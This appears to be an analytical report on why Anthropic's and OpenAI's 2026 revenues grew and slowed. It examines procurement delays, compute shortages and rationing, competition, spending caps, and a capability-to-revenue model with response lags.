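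More than 1,900 Anthropic customers had spent at least $1 million by September, nearly twice as many as in April, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year Has Nearly* (2026). A company that started a nine-month roll-out in April would not have finished until January, so most of the companies that passed $1 million between April and September were probably already customers, or moved much faster than the large companies in the NANDA study.

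Part of the growth came from customers who bought a second kind of product. In the last quarter of 2025, about 30 per cent of the customers spending more than $100,000 used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its own applications. By the third quarter of 2026, more than half did, Financial Express reported. A company that had approved the API for its software team could, for example, later give Claude to its finance department.

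The five customers that supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 account for a small part of its growth. The Indian Express reported that all other customers brought in 64 per cent of revenue in the first quarter and 79 per cent in the third. Spending by the five largest therefore roughly doubled, from about $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while spending by everyone else more than quadrupled, from about $3.0 billion to $13.4 billion.

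A small share of this revenue did not come from ordinary companies adopting AI. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in those nine months came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. OnlyCFO believes these were mainly companies using Claude's answers to improve their own models.

### Buying through a cloud provider

Companies can avoid some of the delay by buying Claude through a cloud provider they have already approved. Sales through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made up almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

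According to Reuters, Anthropic told investors that selling through the three cloud providers lets it reach their existing customers faster than it could on its own. This presumably helps with buyers like those in the NANDA study who preferred to wait for a familiar partner. Even then, a company's security staff may want to check what happens to its data, and someone still has to connect the model and train employees to use it.

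The cloud providers' share of Anthropic's sales climbed quickly until 2025 but hardly changed during the surge of early 2026, so direct sales must have grown about as fast as cloud sales. Easier purchasing through cloud providers may have helped Anthropic win customers in earlier years, but it doesn't explain why revenue accelerated when it did.

### Which spending does procurement delay?

The evidence suggests that procurement delays a company's first spending under its own contract far more than it delays later increases. Anthropic's self-service plan for organisations lets spending grow without a new contract. The plan starts at $20 a month per employee, with usage charged on top at API prices, according to Sacra. Suppose a company buys access for 500 employees, who each use $10 worth of tokens in the first month. Its bill for that month is $15,000. If each employee uses $100 worth a month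 a year later, the monthly bill is $60,000.

Companies also seem to approve a supplier once and then allow its new models with little delay. According to OnlyCFO, model versions released in the six months to September 2026 accounted for more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If every customer had put each version through a nine-month process, hardly any of that revenue could have arrived by September.

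Net revenue retention is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears, because it counts a company in a trial as an existing customer. A bank that spent $500 on a trial in August 2025 and $500,000 in the same quarter of 2026 would appear as a customer whose spending had grown a thousandfold. Most of that increase would have waited for security review, a contract and a roll-out, which are the steps that procurement slows down. Some of the ninefold growth must therefore come from companies leaving the pilot stage, and Anthropic's published figures do not separate them from companies that had already approved Claude and were using it more.

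### Companies that later capped their spending

Some organisations reduced their use of Claude Code in 2026 because of what it cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026). Their spending had apparently risen before managers objected. This suggests that not every increase needed approval in advance. If every increase had, few companies would have spent more than they intended.

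Customers can cut their spending as quickly as they raise it. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted sales still to come at the end of September, less than its revenue for the previous three months. Most customers are therefore under contract for little of what they currently spend, and Forrester advises them to keep resisting long contracts.

The caps do not appear to have reduced spending by Anthropic's biggest customers. Anthropic earned more from each of its five largest customers in the third quarter than in any previous quarter, according to The Indian Express. Hindustan Times reported that Meta and Microsoft, which had spent heavily on Claude, were encouraging staff to use in-house tools instead. It's unclear whether either company is among the top five, because Anthropic does not name them.

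Annual retention figures compare customers' spending with a year earlier, so they don't show a recent spending cap. If a customer spent $10,000 a month in the summer of 2025, reached $120,000 the following June and then capped its spending at $90,000, it would still be spending nine times as much as a year earlier, even though its spending had just fallen by a quarter.

Caps could also slow the next increase, because they add an approval step. Suppose 50 engineers each use $600 worth of tokens a month, and their employer caps each of them at $1,000. A better model then arrives, and each engineer finds $1,500 worth of monthly work for it. Without the cap, the monthly bill would rise from $30,000 to $75,000 as soon as they started using the model, but the cap holds it at $50,000 until someone approves a larger budget.

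## How far does a shortage of computing power delay revenue?

Developers also cap their customers' use when they run short of computing capacity. Every answer takes time on a chip, so a developer can't sell more answers in an hour than its chips can produce. If demand for a new model exceeds that capacity, the developer has to limit how many tokens each customer uses per hour or week (a rate limit), keep a waiting list, let answers slow down, release the model to one group at a time, or charge more. Unless it charges more, its revenue then grows only as fast as it adds capacity.

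OpenAI has used several of these methods. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, many visitors saw only a message that the service was at capacity, according to the newsletter longyield. OpenAI also froze new subscriptions in 2023 and launched GPT-4.5 in stages because it was short of chips.

A shortage that delays a launch also delays the revenue, but the revenue lag doesn't include that wait.

### When demand triples and capacity doesn't

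Suppose a developer sells $100 million of tokens a month and has just enough capacity to meet demand. A better model triples demand within a month at the same price, while capacity grows by 15 per cent a month.

| Month | Demand ($ million) | Capacity ($ million) | Revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 300 | 132 | 132 |
| 4 | 300 | 175 | 175 |
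| 6 | 300 | 231 | 231 |
| 8 | 300 | 306 | 300 |

Customers want three times as much after one month, but revenue takes about eight months to triple. An outsider would see steady growth of 15 per cent a month and might well conclude that customers were slow to adopt the model. The assumed growth in capacity is fairly realistic, since Anthropic's computing bill grew by about 18 per cent a month between the first and second quarters of 2026.

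Higher prices would bring the revenue forward. If the developer could double its price and still fill its machines, it would earn $230 million in the first month instead of $115 million. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* expects developers to end up raising prices, because nobody can forecast demand well enough to build exactly the right number of data centres.

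### Customers who wait and customers who leave

In the example, every customer waits. Over the seven months of shortage, they would have bought about $830 million more in tokens if the developer could have served them. The developer eventually reaches the higher level of monthly revenue, but it never recovers most of the missed sales, because a programmer who fixed a bug by hand in March won't pay for a model to fix it in October.

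Now suppose that customers accounting for $100 million a month of the new demand move to a rival and stay there. The developer's revenue reaches $200 million in the fifth month and then stops growing. It has permanently lost a third of the revenue that its better model could have brought in. The industry may lose much less, because a rival with spare capacity can start earning from those customers immediately.

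Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explained that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have. If they buy too much, idle machines reduce their profits, and if they buy too little, customers leave.

### Limits in 2025

Rationing doesn't always reduce revenue. In late March 2025, when ChatGPT's new image generator became popular, Altman wrote that OpenAI's GPUs were "melting." The company temporarily limited image requests and made free users wait for the feature, which gave people a reason to subscribe.

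Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its Pro and Max subscriptions on 28 August 2025, partly to restrain people who ran Claude Code around the clock. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers. The limits save computing power, and because subscribers who reach them still pay the same monthly fee, Anthropic loses revenue only if they cancel. API limits cost Anthropic more, because every token a customer can't buy is a lost sale.

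The weekly limits can't explain much of Anthropic's slowdown in the second half of 2025. They applied for only about a month of the third quarter, when growth had already slowed, and subscriptions were a small part of Anthropic's revenue.

### Anthropic's shortage in spring 2026

The shortage in spring 2026 was more serious. On 6 May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but revenue and usage had grown an annualised 80-fold in the first quarter. He called that pace "too hard to handle", Fortune (2026) reported. According to VentureBeat, he said this growth had caused Anthropic's "difficulties with compute".

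The 80-fold growth Amodei described is an annual rate, equivalent to about threefold a quarter. Anthropic had planned for tenfold a year, or about 1.8-fold a quarter. Starting from a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025, it would have reached about $16 billion by the end of March under its plan and about $27 billion at the pace Amodei described. Demand was therefore about 70 per cent higher than planned after one quarter.

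The tenfold plan is hard to reconcile with earlier reports that Anthropic expected at most about $18 billion of revenue in 2026. If its run rate had grown at a constant percentage rate from $9 billion to $90 billion over the year, revenue would have been about $35 billion. Amodei may have meant the most growth the company had prepared for, rather than what it had budgeted.

Customers noticed the shortage before he explained it. Axios reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages in early April. Tech Brew (2026) reported later that month that frequent downtime was pushing some companies to competitors. Some developers had also begun leaving for OpenAI's coding agent.

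Users complained that Claude Code had become worse. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* suggested that Anthropic might have allowed this to save computing power. It also said that removing Claude Code from cheap plans could look like another form of rationing. The timing fits a shortage but doesn't prove that one was the cause, since a software fault could also make an agent worse.

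Anthropic could not just order more machines for the following month. It buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so it would have ordered many of the machines it used in the first quarter of 2026 between mid-2024 and early 2025, when its run rate was no more than $2 billion. Electricity was also scarce. The head of a cloud infrastructure company told The Wall Street Journal that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, according to Tech Brew.

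Renting an existing data centre was faster. SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to its Colossus computing clusters for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the investment firm inter.capital. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Around the time of the deal, Anthropic substantially raised API limits for its Opus models and stopped tightening Claude Code limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

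The two companies later expanded the agreement. Anthropic's prospectus put the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

### More revenue from the same chips

A developer can also serve more usage without waiting for construction by making its models need less computing power, keeping its machines busier, or moving chips from research to serving customers. Anthropic's accounts suggest that such changes made a large difference.

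The table combines percentages from Hindustan Times with totals from Tom's Hardware and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, and the quarterly amounts are approximate. The computing bill covers research and training as well as serving customers.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing bill ($ billion) | Bill as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 251% |
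| April to June 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 176% |
| January to March 2026 | 4.73 | 3.40 | 72% |
| April to June 2026 | 11.56 | 5.55 | 48% |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 58% |

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while its computing costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If revenue had grown only as fast as its computing costs, it would have been about $3 billion instead of $11.6 billion.

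Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose even more slowly, from $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 to $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Its revenue per dollar of serving cost rose sixfold, from about $1.14 to $6.84. Without that improvement, serving customers would have cost more than $14 billion, exceeding Anthropic's entire computing bill of $8.95 billion.

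Better software probably explains only part of the rise in revenue per dollar. Higher prices, a different mix of products and the use of previously idle machines would also raise it, though idle machines can be filled only once. Tom's Hardware noted that the shortage itself may have held down serving costs, since Anthropic could not spend money on capacity it didn't have.

A developer can also move chips from research to serving customers. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. If the company had shifted another 10 per cent of its total computing from research to serving, and the chips had suited both jobs equally well, serving capacity would have risen by at least 37 per cent. If capacity instead grew by 15 per cent a month, the same increase would take more than two months.

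Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool, so it could presumably move some of them between uses quickly. It doesn't disclose how it divides them. Taking chips from research would delay later models, and the company may have judged that delay worse than losing some sales in the spring. If so, the shortage was partly a result of how it chose to use its limited chips.

### Shortage or weak demand?

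Outsiders can't tell a shortage of chips from a shortage of customers by revenue alone. But a developer with too few chips should raise prices, turn work away and have hardly any idle machines, and its revenue should jump when it gets a new data centre. A developer with too few customers would be more likely to cut prices and relax usage limits, and a new data centre would mostly add to its costs.

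Events in spring 2026 are consistent with a shortage of computing power. API prices rose in April, and Anthropic was limiting use even by paying customers. But Anthropic's revenue run rate had grown by about 55 per cent a month between mid-February and early April, so the shortage can't have held revenue growth to the pace at which new hardware arrived. The tighter limits at peak hours also suggest that capacity was less scarce at other times, so customers with jobs that could run overnight may have had to wait only a few hours.

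The evidence for the summer is mixed. The price cuts and contract discounts that Nolan reported for the third quarter point to weak demand. A company with more demand than it can serve has little reason to offer discounts, except perhaps in return for a long commitment. A lower price on a new model is weaker evidence, because the model may need less computing power for the same work.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill. According to its prospectus, this capacity cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its willingness to pay more suggests that it expected to use the capacity.

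But Anthropic may have wanted those machines for research, or ordered them in the spring when it expected faster growth. It can't leave the SpaceX contract until early 2027. The computing bill grew by 78 per cent between the second and third quarters, while revenue grew by only 47 per cent. Some of the new capacity may have had too few paying customers, although the higher price of short-term capacity also raised the bill.

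Revenue growth slowed after Anthropic relaxed its limits in May. The run rate rose from $47 billion at some point that month to $65 billion at the end of July, or by between 11 and 18 per cent a month, after growing by at least 30 per cent a month in the weeks before. If many customers had been waiting with work that Anthropic couldn't handle, growth should have sped up, at least briefly. This comparison is imperfect because SpaceX was still delivering capacity, Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for part of June, and Anthropic may have used some of the new chips for research.

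Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. More hardware could explain some of the rise, and so could the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic says the model cut the cost per task by about 40 per cent through a lower price and better efficiency. A cheaper, more efficient model attracts customers and lets the same chips finish more work, so its effects are hard to separate from those of new capacity.

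No public figure shows how much of Anthropic's capacity went unused. The claim that demand has always exceeded supply comes from a company that was selling shares, and some investors' forecasts depend on that claim. For example, 22V Research (2026) projects revenue for 2027 and 2028 from Anthropic's contracted capacity and assumes there will be enough demand. This method works only if customers want nearly everything the new machines can produce.

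The run rate still gives a rough limit on the delay for customers who stayed. Even if all $18 billion added between May and the end of July came from demand that already existed in early May, it arrived no more than three months late. Some of it must have been new demand, so the average delay was probably a matter of weeks. Demand that Anthropic still couldn't meet in July would have waited longer, and sales lost to OpenAI might never have come back.

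## Why did growth slow in mid-2026 while models kept improving?

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144 per cent ($6.8 billion) in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47 per cent ($5.4 billion) in the third. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to be the main reason for the slowdown, since Anthropic had loosened its usage limits by the summer and was giving discounts. Models also kept improving. Epoch AI's best score rose from 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, at least as fast as its usual 14 points a year.

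### Two stages of the slowdown

Anthropic's run rate grew by at least 30 per cent a month in the spring. Growth then slowed in two steps and partly recovered in October, when the run rate rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion.

| Period | Main releases | Growth in Anthropic's run rate, per month |
|---|---|---|
| May to end of July | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 | 11–18% |
| August and September | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4–5% |
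| October | | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 is the release that least fits the idea that revenue follows capability within weeks. Anthropic put it on sale on 24 July, and the two months of slowest growth in the period followed. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, from Hürriyet Daily News, reports the company's claim that each new version of Claude has boosted sales. Sales might have been even weaker without Opus 5, but the run rate shows no sign of a boost. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, fits the claim better.

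The two September releases came too late to explain much of the fall in quarterly growth, which compares sales around mid-May with sales around mid-August. Fable 5's suspension doesn't explain the fall either, because almost all of the lost sales were in the second quarter, which made third-quarter growth look slightly better.

### OpenAI's disputed $70 billion

OpenAI's revenue growth sped up while Anthropic's slowed. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, according to figures from The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. OpenAI does not publish accounts, so these amounts are less certain than Anthropic's.

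OpenAI's run rates are harder to follow. The company started the year at about $20 billion, and in August Bloomberg reported more than $40 billion, as Fortune (2026) noted. On 29 September, Axios reported a figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, citing documents OpenAI had given its investors.

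The higher number seems to have come from mixing net and gross accounting. The $40 billion figure for August was already an attempt to put OpenAI's revenue on the gross basis that Anthropic uses, according to the Financial Times account in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. When OpenAI later told investors that revenue had grown by 70 per cent, the investors applied that growth to the $40 billion, as Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explained. This gave $68 billion, the figure CNBC had reported.

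It is less clear who calculated the $68 billion figure. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure at an investor event. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reported that a person familiar with the matter told CNBC the figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships.

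The $50 billion figure is now well supported, because OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, confirmed it publicly in November and it fits the quarterly revenue. Sales of $10 billion in the quarter equal an annual rate of $40 billion around mid-August, the middle of the quarter. Sales would have had to grow 75 per cent in a month to reach an annual rate of $70 billion in September on the same accounting.

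OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Sales had surged after GPT-6 launched in early September. Since the run rate hardly moved after the end of that month, most of the surge must have come within about four weeks of the launch.

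### The two companies together

Anthropic's slowdown looks much milder when its revenue is added to OpenAI's.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Combined ($ billion) | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 | |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 75% |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 48% |

Anthropic and OpenAI together added more revenue in the third quarter ($8.7 billion) than in the second ($7.8 billion), but their combined percentage growth fell by about a third. These totals mix Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's net revenue.

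Run rates also grew more slowly as the year went on. You and Bye noted in August that the combined run rate had nearly doubled in the first quarter, from $30 billion to about $55 billion, then took around four months to nearly double again, to $105 billion. That slower growth was still faster than in 2025.

Later figures make the slowdown clearer. The combined run rate was about $121 billion at the end of September. If OpenAI was already flat in October, the combined run rate rose 8 per cent that month to $131 billion, compared with an average rise of about 14 per cent a month in 2025. The August figure of $105 billion is probably too high on OpenAI's usual accounting, because it includes the scaled-up $40 billion. OpenAI's quarterly revenue suggests a run rate of roughly $35 billion at the end of July, which would put the combined run rate at $100 billion and growth at about 10 per cent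 a month in August and September.

### Did customers move to OpenAI?

Daily use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rose tenfold between early August and late October, according to Hindustan Times. This increase doesn't show how many programmers were spending less on Claude.

Business spending that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI can explain only a small part of Anthropic's slowdown. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Friar said OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter while consumer sales grew by 20 per cent, and that each now supplied half of revenue. Business sales therefore rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion. If Anthropic had kept growing at 144 per cent, its revenue for the quarter would have been $28 billion, $11 billion more than it was. Even if OpenAI's extra business sales of roughly $2.5 billion had all come from Anthropic, they would account for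 less than a quarter of that gap.

The limit is not strict, because OpenAI was cutting prices. It cut the price of one flagship model by a factor of five in July, so a customer who moved $100 of work from Claude may have paid OpenAI much less than $100. The timing is a bigger problem, because Anthropic's growth had already dropped before Codex took off in August.

The explanation fits the figures for August and September alone much better. If Anthropic's run rate had kept growing at 14 per cent a month after July, it would have been about $13 billion higher at the end of September. OpenAI's run rate probably rose by around $15 billion in those two months. If businesses accounted for three-quarters of that increase, as they did over the whole quarter, their extra spending at OpenAI came to about $11 billion a year, close to Anthropic's $13 billion shortfall.

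In October the positions reversed, with Anthropic adding $10 billion while OpenAI added almost nothing. The totals are consistent with either customers shifting work to whichever company has the better model or separate groups of customers responding to each company's releases.

### Complaints, data rules and summer holidays

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's weak quarter partly to the quality of its models compared with its rivals'. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that Astra was impressive. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter, even though Opus 4.7 was on sale for most of it. Complaints may matter more once customers have a good alternative, which fits both the second stage of the slowdown and the recovery after Opus 5.5.

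Mowshowitz also mentions Fable 5's data-retention rules, but the model made up only about 11 per cent of spending on Claude in Ramp's sample. If its sales had been twice as high without the rules, and half of the extra had replaced spending on other Claude models, Anthropic's run rate at the end of July would have been less than 6 per cent higher.

Holidays may have lowered August's sales a little, but they seem unlikely to explain most of the slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, some people blame the season because businesses use less AI while staff are on holiday, and Anthropic warns in its filing that holidays can move its run rate (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). But Anthropic's run rate for the end of September was only $6 billion above July's, even though it covers sales from 3 to 30 September, when most people were back at work. OpenAI's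 business sales also doubled over the same summer, and in 2025 Anthropic grew faster in the third quarter than in the fourth.

### Large customers and spending caps

If Meta's and Microsoft's shift to in-house tools had caused the slowdown, Anthropic's growth should have held up among its other customers.

Anthropic's five largest customers made the slowdown in the third quarter somewhat worse, but most of it came from other customers. The five largest customers' shares of revenue imply that their spending grew by about 17 per cent, from about $3.0 billion in the second quarter to $3.6 billion in the third, assuming they were the same five throughout. Revenue from everyone else grew by about 57 per cent, after growing by about 180 per cent the quarter before. If the five largest had kept pace with the rest, Anthropic's total revenue would have grown by 57 per cent instead of 47.

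Caps on token spending could have affected many more companies, but there are no public figures on how many firms imposed them or how much they saved. OpenAI's business sales were growing so fast that caps can't have reduced overall AI spending by much. They may instead have led engineers with a fixed budget to choose cheaper tokens. In that case, caps and the shift to OpenAI are overlapping explanations.

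Wasteful use by customers in the spring could also make the slowdown look steeper than it was. If $1 billion of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue came from careless use that stopped in the summer, growth without it would have been 123 per cent in the second quarter and 61 per cent in the third. That is still a large fall, and removing most of it would take several billion dollars of waste.

### Cheaper models

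Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. Customers on Vercel's gateway switched quickly to open models, whose share of the text processed there rose from 13 per cent in April to more than half in August.

Anthropic nevertheless kept nearly two-thirds of spending on the gateway in August, about the same as in July. If customers had been moving a lot of Claude work to cheap models, Anthropic's share should have dropped. For example, if customers spend $65 on Claude and $35 on other models, then move $10 worth of Claude work to an open model that does it for $1, Anthropic's share falls from 65 to 60 per cent. The steady share suggests that open models mostly took on new work or work that had never earned Anthropic much,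 unless its rivals were losing business just as fast.

Revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent if usage had been the same and Anthropic had not cut prices and discounted contracts, which reduced revenue by $600 million. Lower prices can also increase usage. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argued that even a 90 per cent price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. Usage would have to grow tenfold to offset a cut of that size, so revenue could still fall temporarily if prices dropped all at once.

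### Has demand for coding agents peaked?

Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, says the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances is why the third quarter was weak. He thinks exponential growth may continue, but demand for Claude Code and the company's other products may also be nearing saturation.

Anthropic has already reached many of the biggest buyers. More than half of the Fortune 500 spent at least $100,000 with it over twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Because these companies are already customers, Anthropic can increase its revenue from them only by selling them more.

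The whole market for coding agents does not seem to have been saturated in the third quarter, because OpenAI's growth rose from 18 to nearly 50 per cent, and Friar named coding as one of the products behind the growth in business sales. Anthropic's recovery in October is further evidence against a hard ceiling on demand. The published figures to the end of October contain no month in which both companies stalled.

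Gradual saturation is harder to rule out. Companies may have handed over the easiest programming work first and found less to add each month, which would slow combined growth without stopping it. OpenAI's flat autumn would fit this explanation, although the people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal attributed it more to GPT-6.2.

### What would count as a recovery?

Mowshowitz wrote in late October that growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter. Monthly growth had already risen from 4 or 5 per cent to 14 per cent. The $81 billion run rate had also passed the roughly $74 billion that investors expected for the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, assuming the investors' figure was also a run rate.

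Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth would slow in the fourth quarter even if the company reached the run rate it reportedly expects. An attendee at its October investor day said that the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year, Mint reported. To get there from $81 billion, the run rate would have to grow about 17 per cent in both November and December. Fourth-quarter revenue would then be about $24 billion, up a little over 40 per cent, compared with growth of 47 per cent in the third quarter. If the run rate stayed at $81 billion, revenue would be about $20 billion, up about 20 per cent.

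## Does revenue growth come from new capability or from the spread of old capability?

Releases are only weeks apart, so a single case can rarely show whether customers were paying for a new capability or still finding uses for an old one. Comparing capability and revenue over several years might help, but both have risen almost continuously since 2023. They would therefore correlate closely whether customers respond to a better model in a week, in a year or not at all.

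### Tenfold revenue for every 15 points

You and Bye point to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and research. It uses a simple rule: the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. As a formula, the rule is

R = A × 10^(C/15)

where R is revenue, C is the best score and A is a constant that sets the overall level. A gain of 5 points multiplies revenue by about 2.2, and three such gains multiply it by 10.

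Published figures fit the rule if the count starts in early 2023, when OpenAI was earning about $200 million a year and GPT-4 scored 126. By May 2026, the leading developer was Anthropic, with a revenue run rate of $47 billion, and the best score was almost 162. The leading developer's revenue had risen 235-fold while the best score rose 35.5 points, which is a tenfold rise in revenue for every 15 points.

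At the end of 2023, the best score was still 126, but OpenAI's run rate was already $2 billion. Measured from then to July 2026, when Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion, revenue rose tenfold for every 24 points. This differs greatly from the earlier result because revenue grew about tenfold during 2023 while the best score did not change.

The forecasters who proposed the rule warn that it leaves out other things that raise revenue, such as the share of computing capacity a developer uses to serve customers and the margin it earns on them. Even if those stayed constant, they think revenue might not rise exponentially with the ECI. They adjust for this by judgement, and mostly expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year rather than assuming that Anthropic's tenfold growth will continue.

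### Why steady progress hides the lag

The rule has no delay in it, but it is easy to add one. If customers respond after L years, today's revenue depends on the best score L years ago:

R(t) = A × 10^(C(t − L)/15)

Suppose the best score rises in a straight line by g points a year. The score L years ago was then gL points lower than today's, and the formula becomes

R(t) = A × 10^(−gL/15) × 10^(C(t)/15)

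The lag now appears only in the middle term, which is constant. With progress of 14 points a year and a lag of half a year, that term is 0.34. We can't observe A directly and can only estimate it by fitting the formula to the same revenue figures. Someone who assumes no lag will get an A that is 0.34 times as large, and their formula will match every revenue figure equally well. More years of the same steady progress would not help us tell whether there is a lag.

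A small example shows what is at stake.

| Date | Best score | Best score six months earlier | Revenue ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 140 | 133 | 10 |
| In six months | 147 | 140 | 29 |
| In a year | 154 | 147 | 86 |

Two accounts fit the whole table. In one, customers respond immediately, and models that score 140 are worth $10 billion a year. In the other, customers respond six months later, and the same models are worth $29 billion a year, most of which developers have yet to receive.

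Revenue differs between the two cases only when the pace of progress changes. If models stopped improving at 154, revenue would stay at $86 billion in the first case and climb to about $250 billion over the next six months in the second. A sudden jump in capability would also reveal the lag, as would a bend, where progress becomes permanently faster or slower. Gradual acceleration would reveal much less, because slightly changing the figure of 15 can produce nearly the same revenue.

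### The bend of September 2024

The growth rate of the best score has clearly changed only once since GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 6 to 14 points a year when the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Under the rule, revenue should have grown 2.5-fold a year before this change took effect and 8.6-fold a year afterwards.

According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in 2026 up to August. They combine the two companies' revenue so that Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI does not exaggerate the growth. The predictions in this table were calculated from these figures for this report and are not published estimates.

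| Assumed response to better models | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| All at once, after six months | 2.5 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| All at once, after a year | 2.5 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Spread evenly over one year | 2.7 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Spread evenly over two years | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Actual growth | 3.1 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

Revenue growth sped up after the bend, as the rule predicts, but more slowly than it would have if revenue had responded immediately. A response spread over a little less than two years fits best. A single delay of nine or ten months fits almost as well, so the annual figures cannot show whether the response was gradual or sudden.

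If revenue responded gradually to new capability, much of the revenue from existing models would still be to come. With a one-year response, revenue would eventually have reached almost three times its August 2026 level even if models had stopped improving that month. With a two-year response, it would have reached between eight and nine times that level, or about $900 billion a year. You and Bye make the milder guess that AI will still eventually be a trillion-dollar industry if combined revenue passes $300 billion and progress then freezes in August 2027.

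Revenue growth in the autumn of 2026 counts against the larger number. Combined revenue grew by only 8 to 10 per cent a month between August and October, or about threefold a year, whereas steady progress of 14 points a year would imply nearly 20 per cent a month. The best score did not change from early June until at least mid-August, which could explain part of the shortfall if revenue responds suddenly after a short lag. If the response is spread over one or two years, such a brief pause would have little effect, and the rule would still predict growth of about 17 per cent a month or more. In that case, something else, such as saturation, price cuts or capped budgets, must have held revenue back and outweighed the effect the table is meant to measure.

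### A jump as well as a bend

The table also leaves out a one-off jump in performance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that reasoning models brought this jump as well as faster progress. On 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models. By the rule, a jump of that size should double revenue once, on top of the faster growth.

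Including the jump makes a short lag look even less likely. With a six-month delay, revenue should have grown about 14-fold in 2025, three times the actual growth. Spreading the response over two and a half years fits actual growth much better, giving increases of 2.8-fold, 5.0-fold and 7.4-fold.

A sudden response after about fifteen months also fits fairly well, but it shows how misleading this method can be. Under that assumption, revenue would double in December 2025. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026, but this was when coding agent use grew rapidly after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The formula doesn't account for coding agents, so using it would mean attributing their revenue to o1-preview.

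### How much weight can the bend bear?

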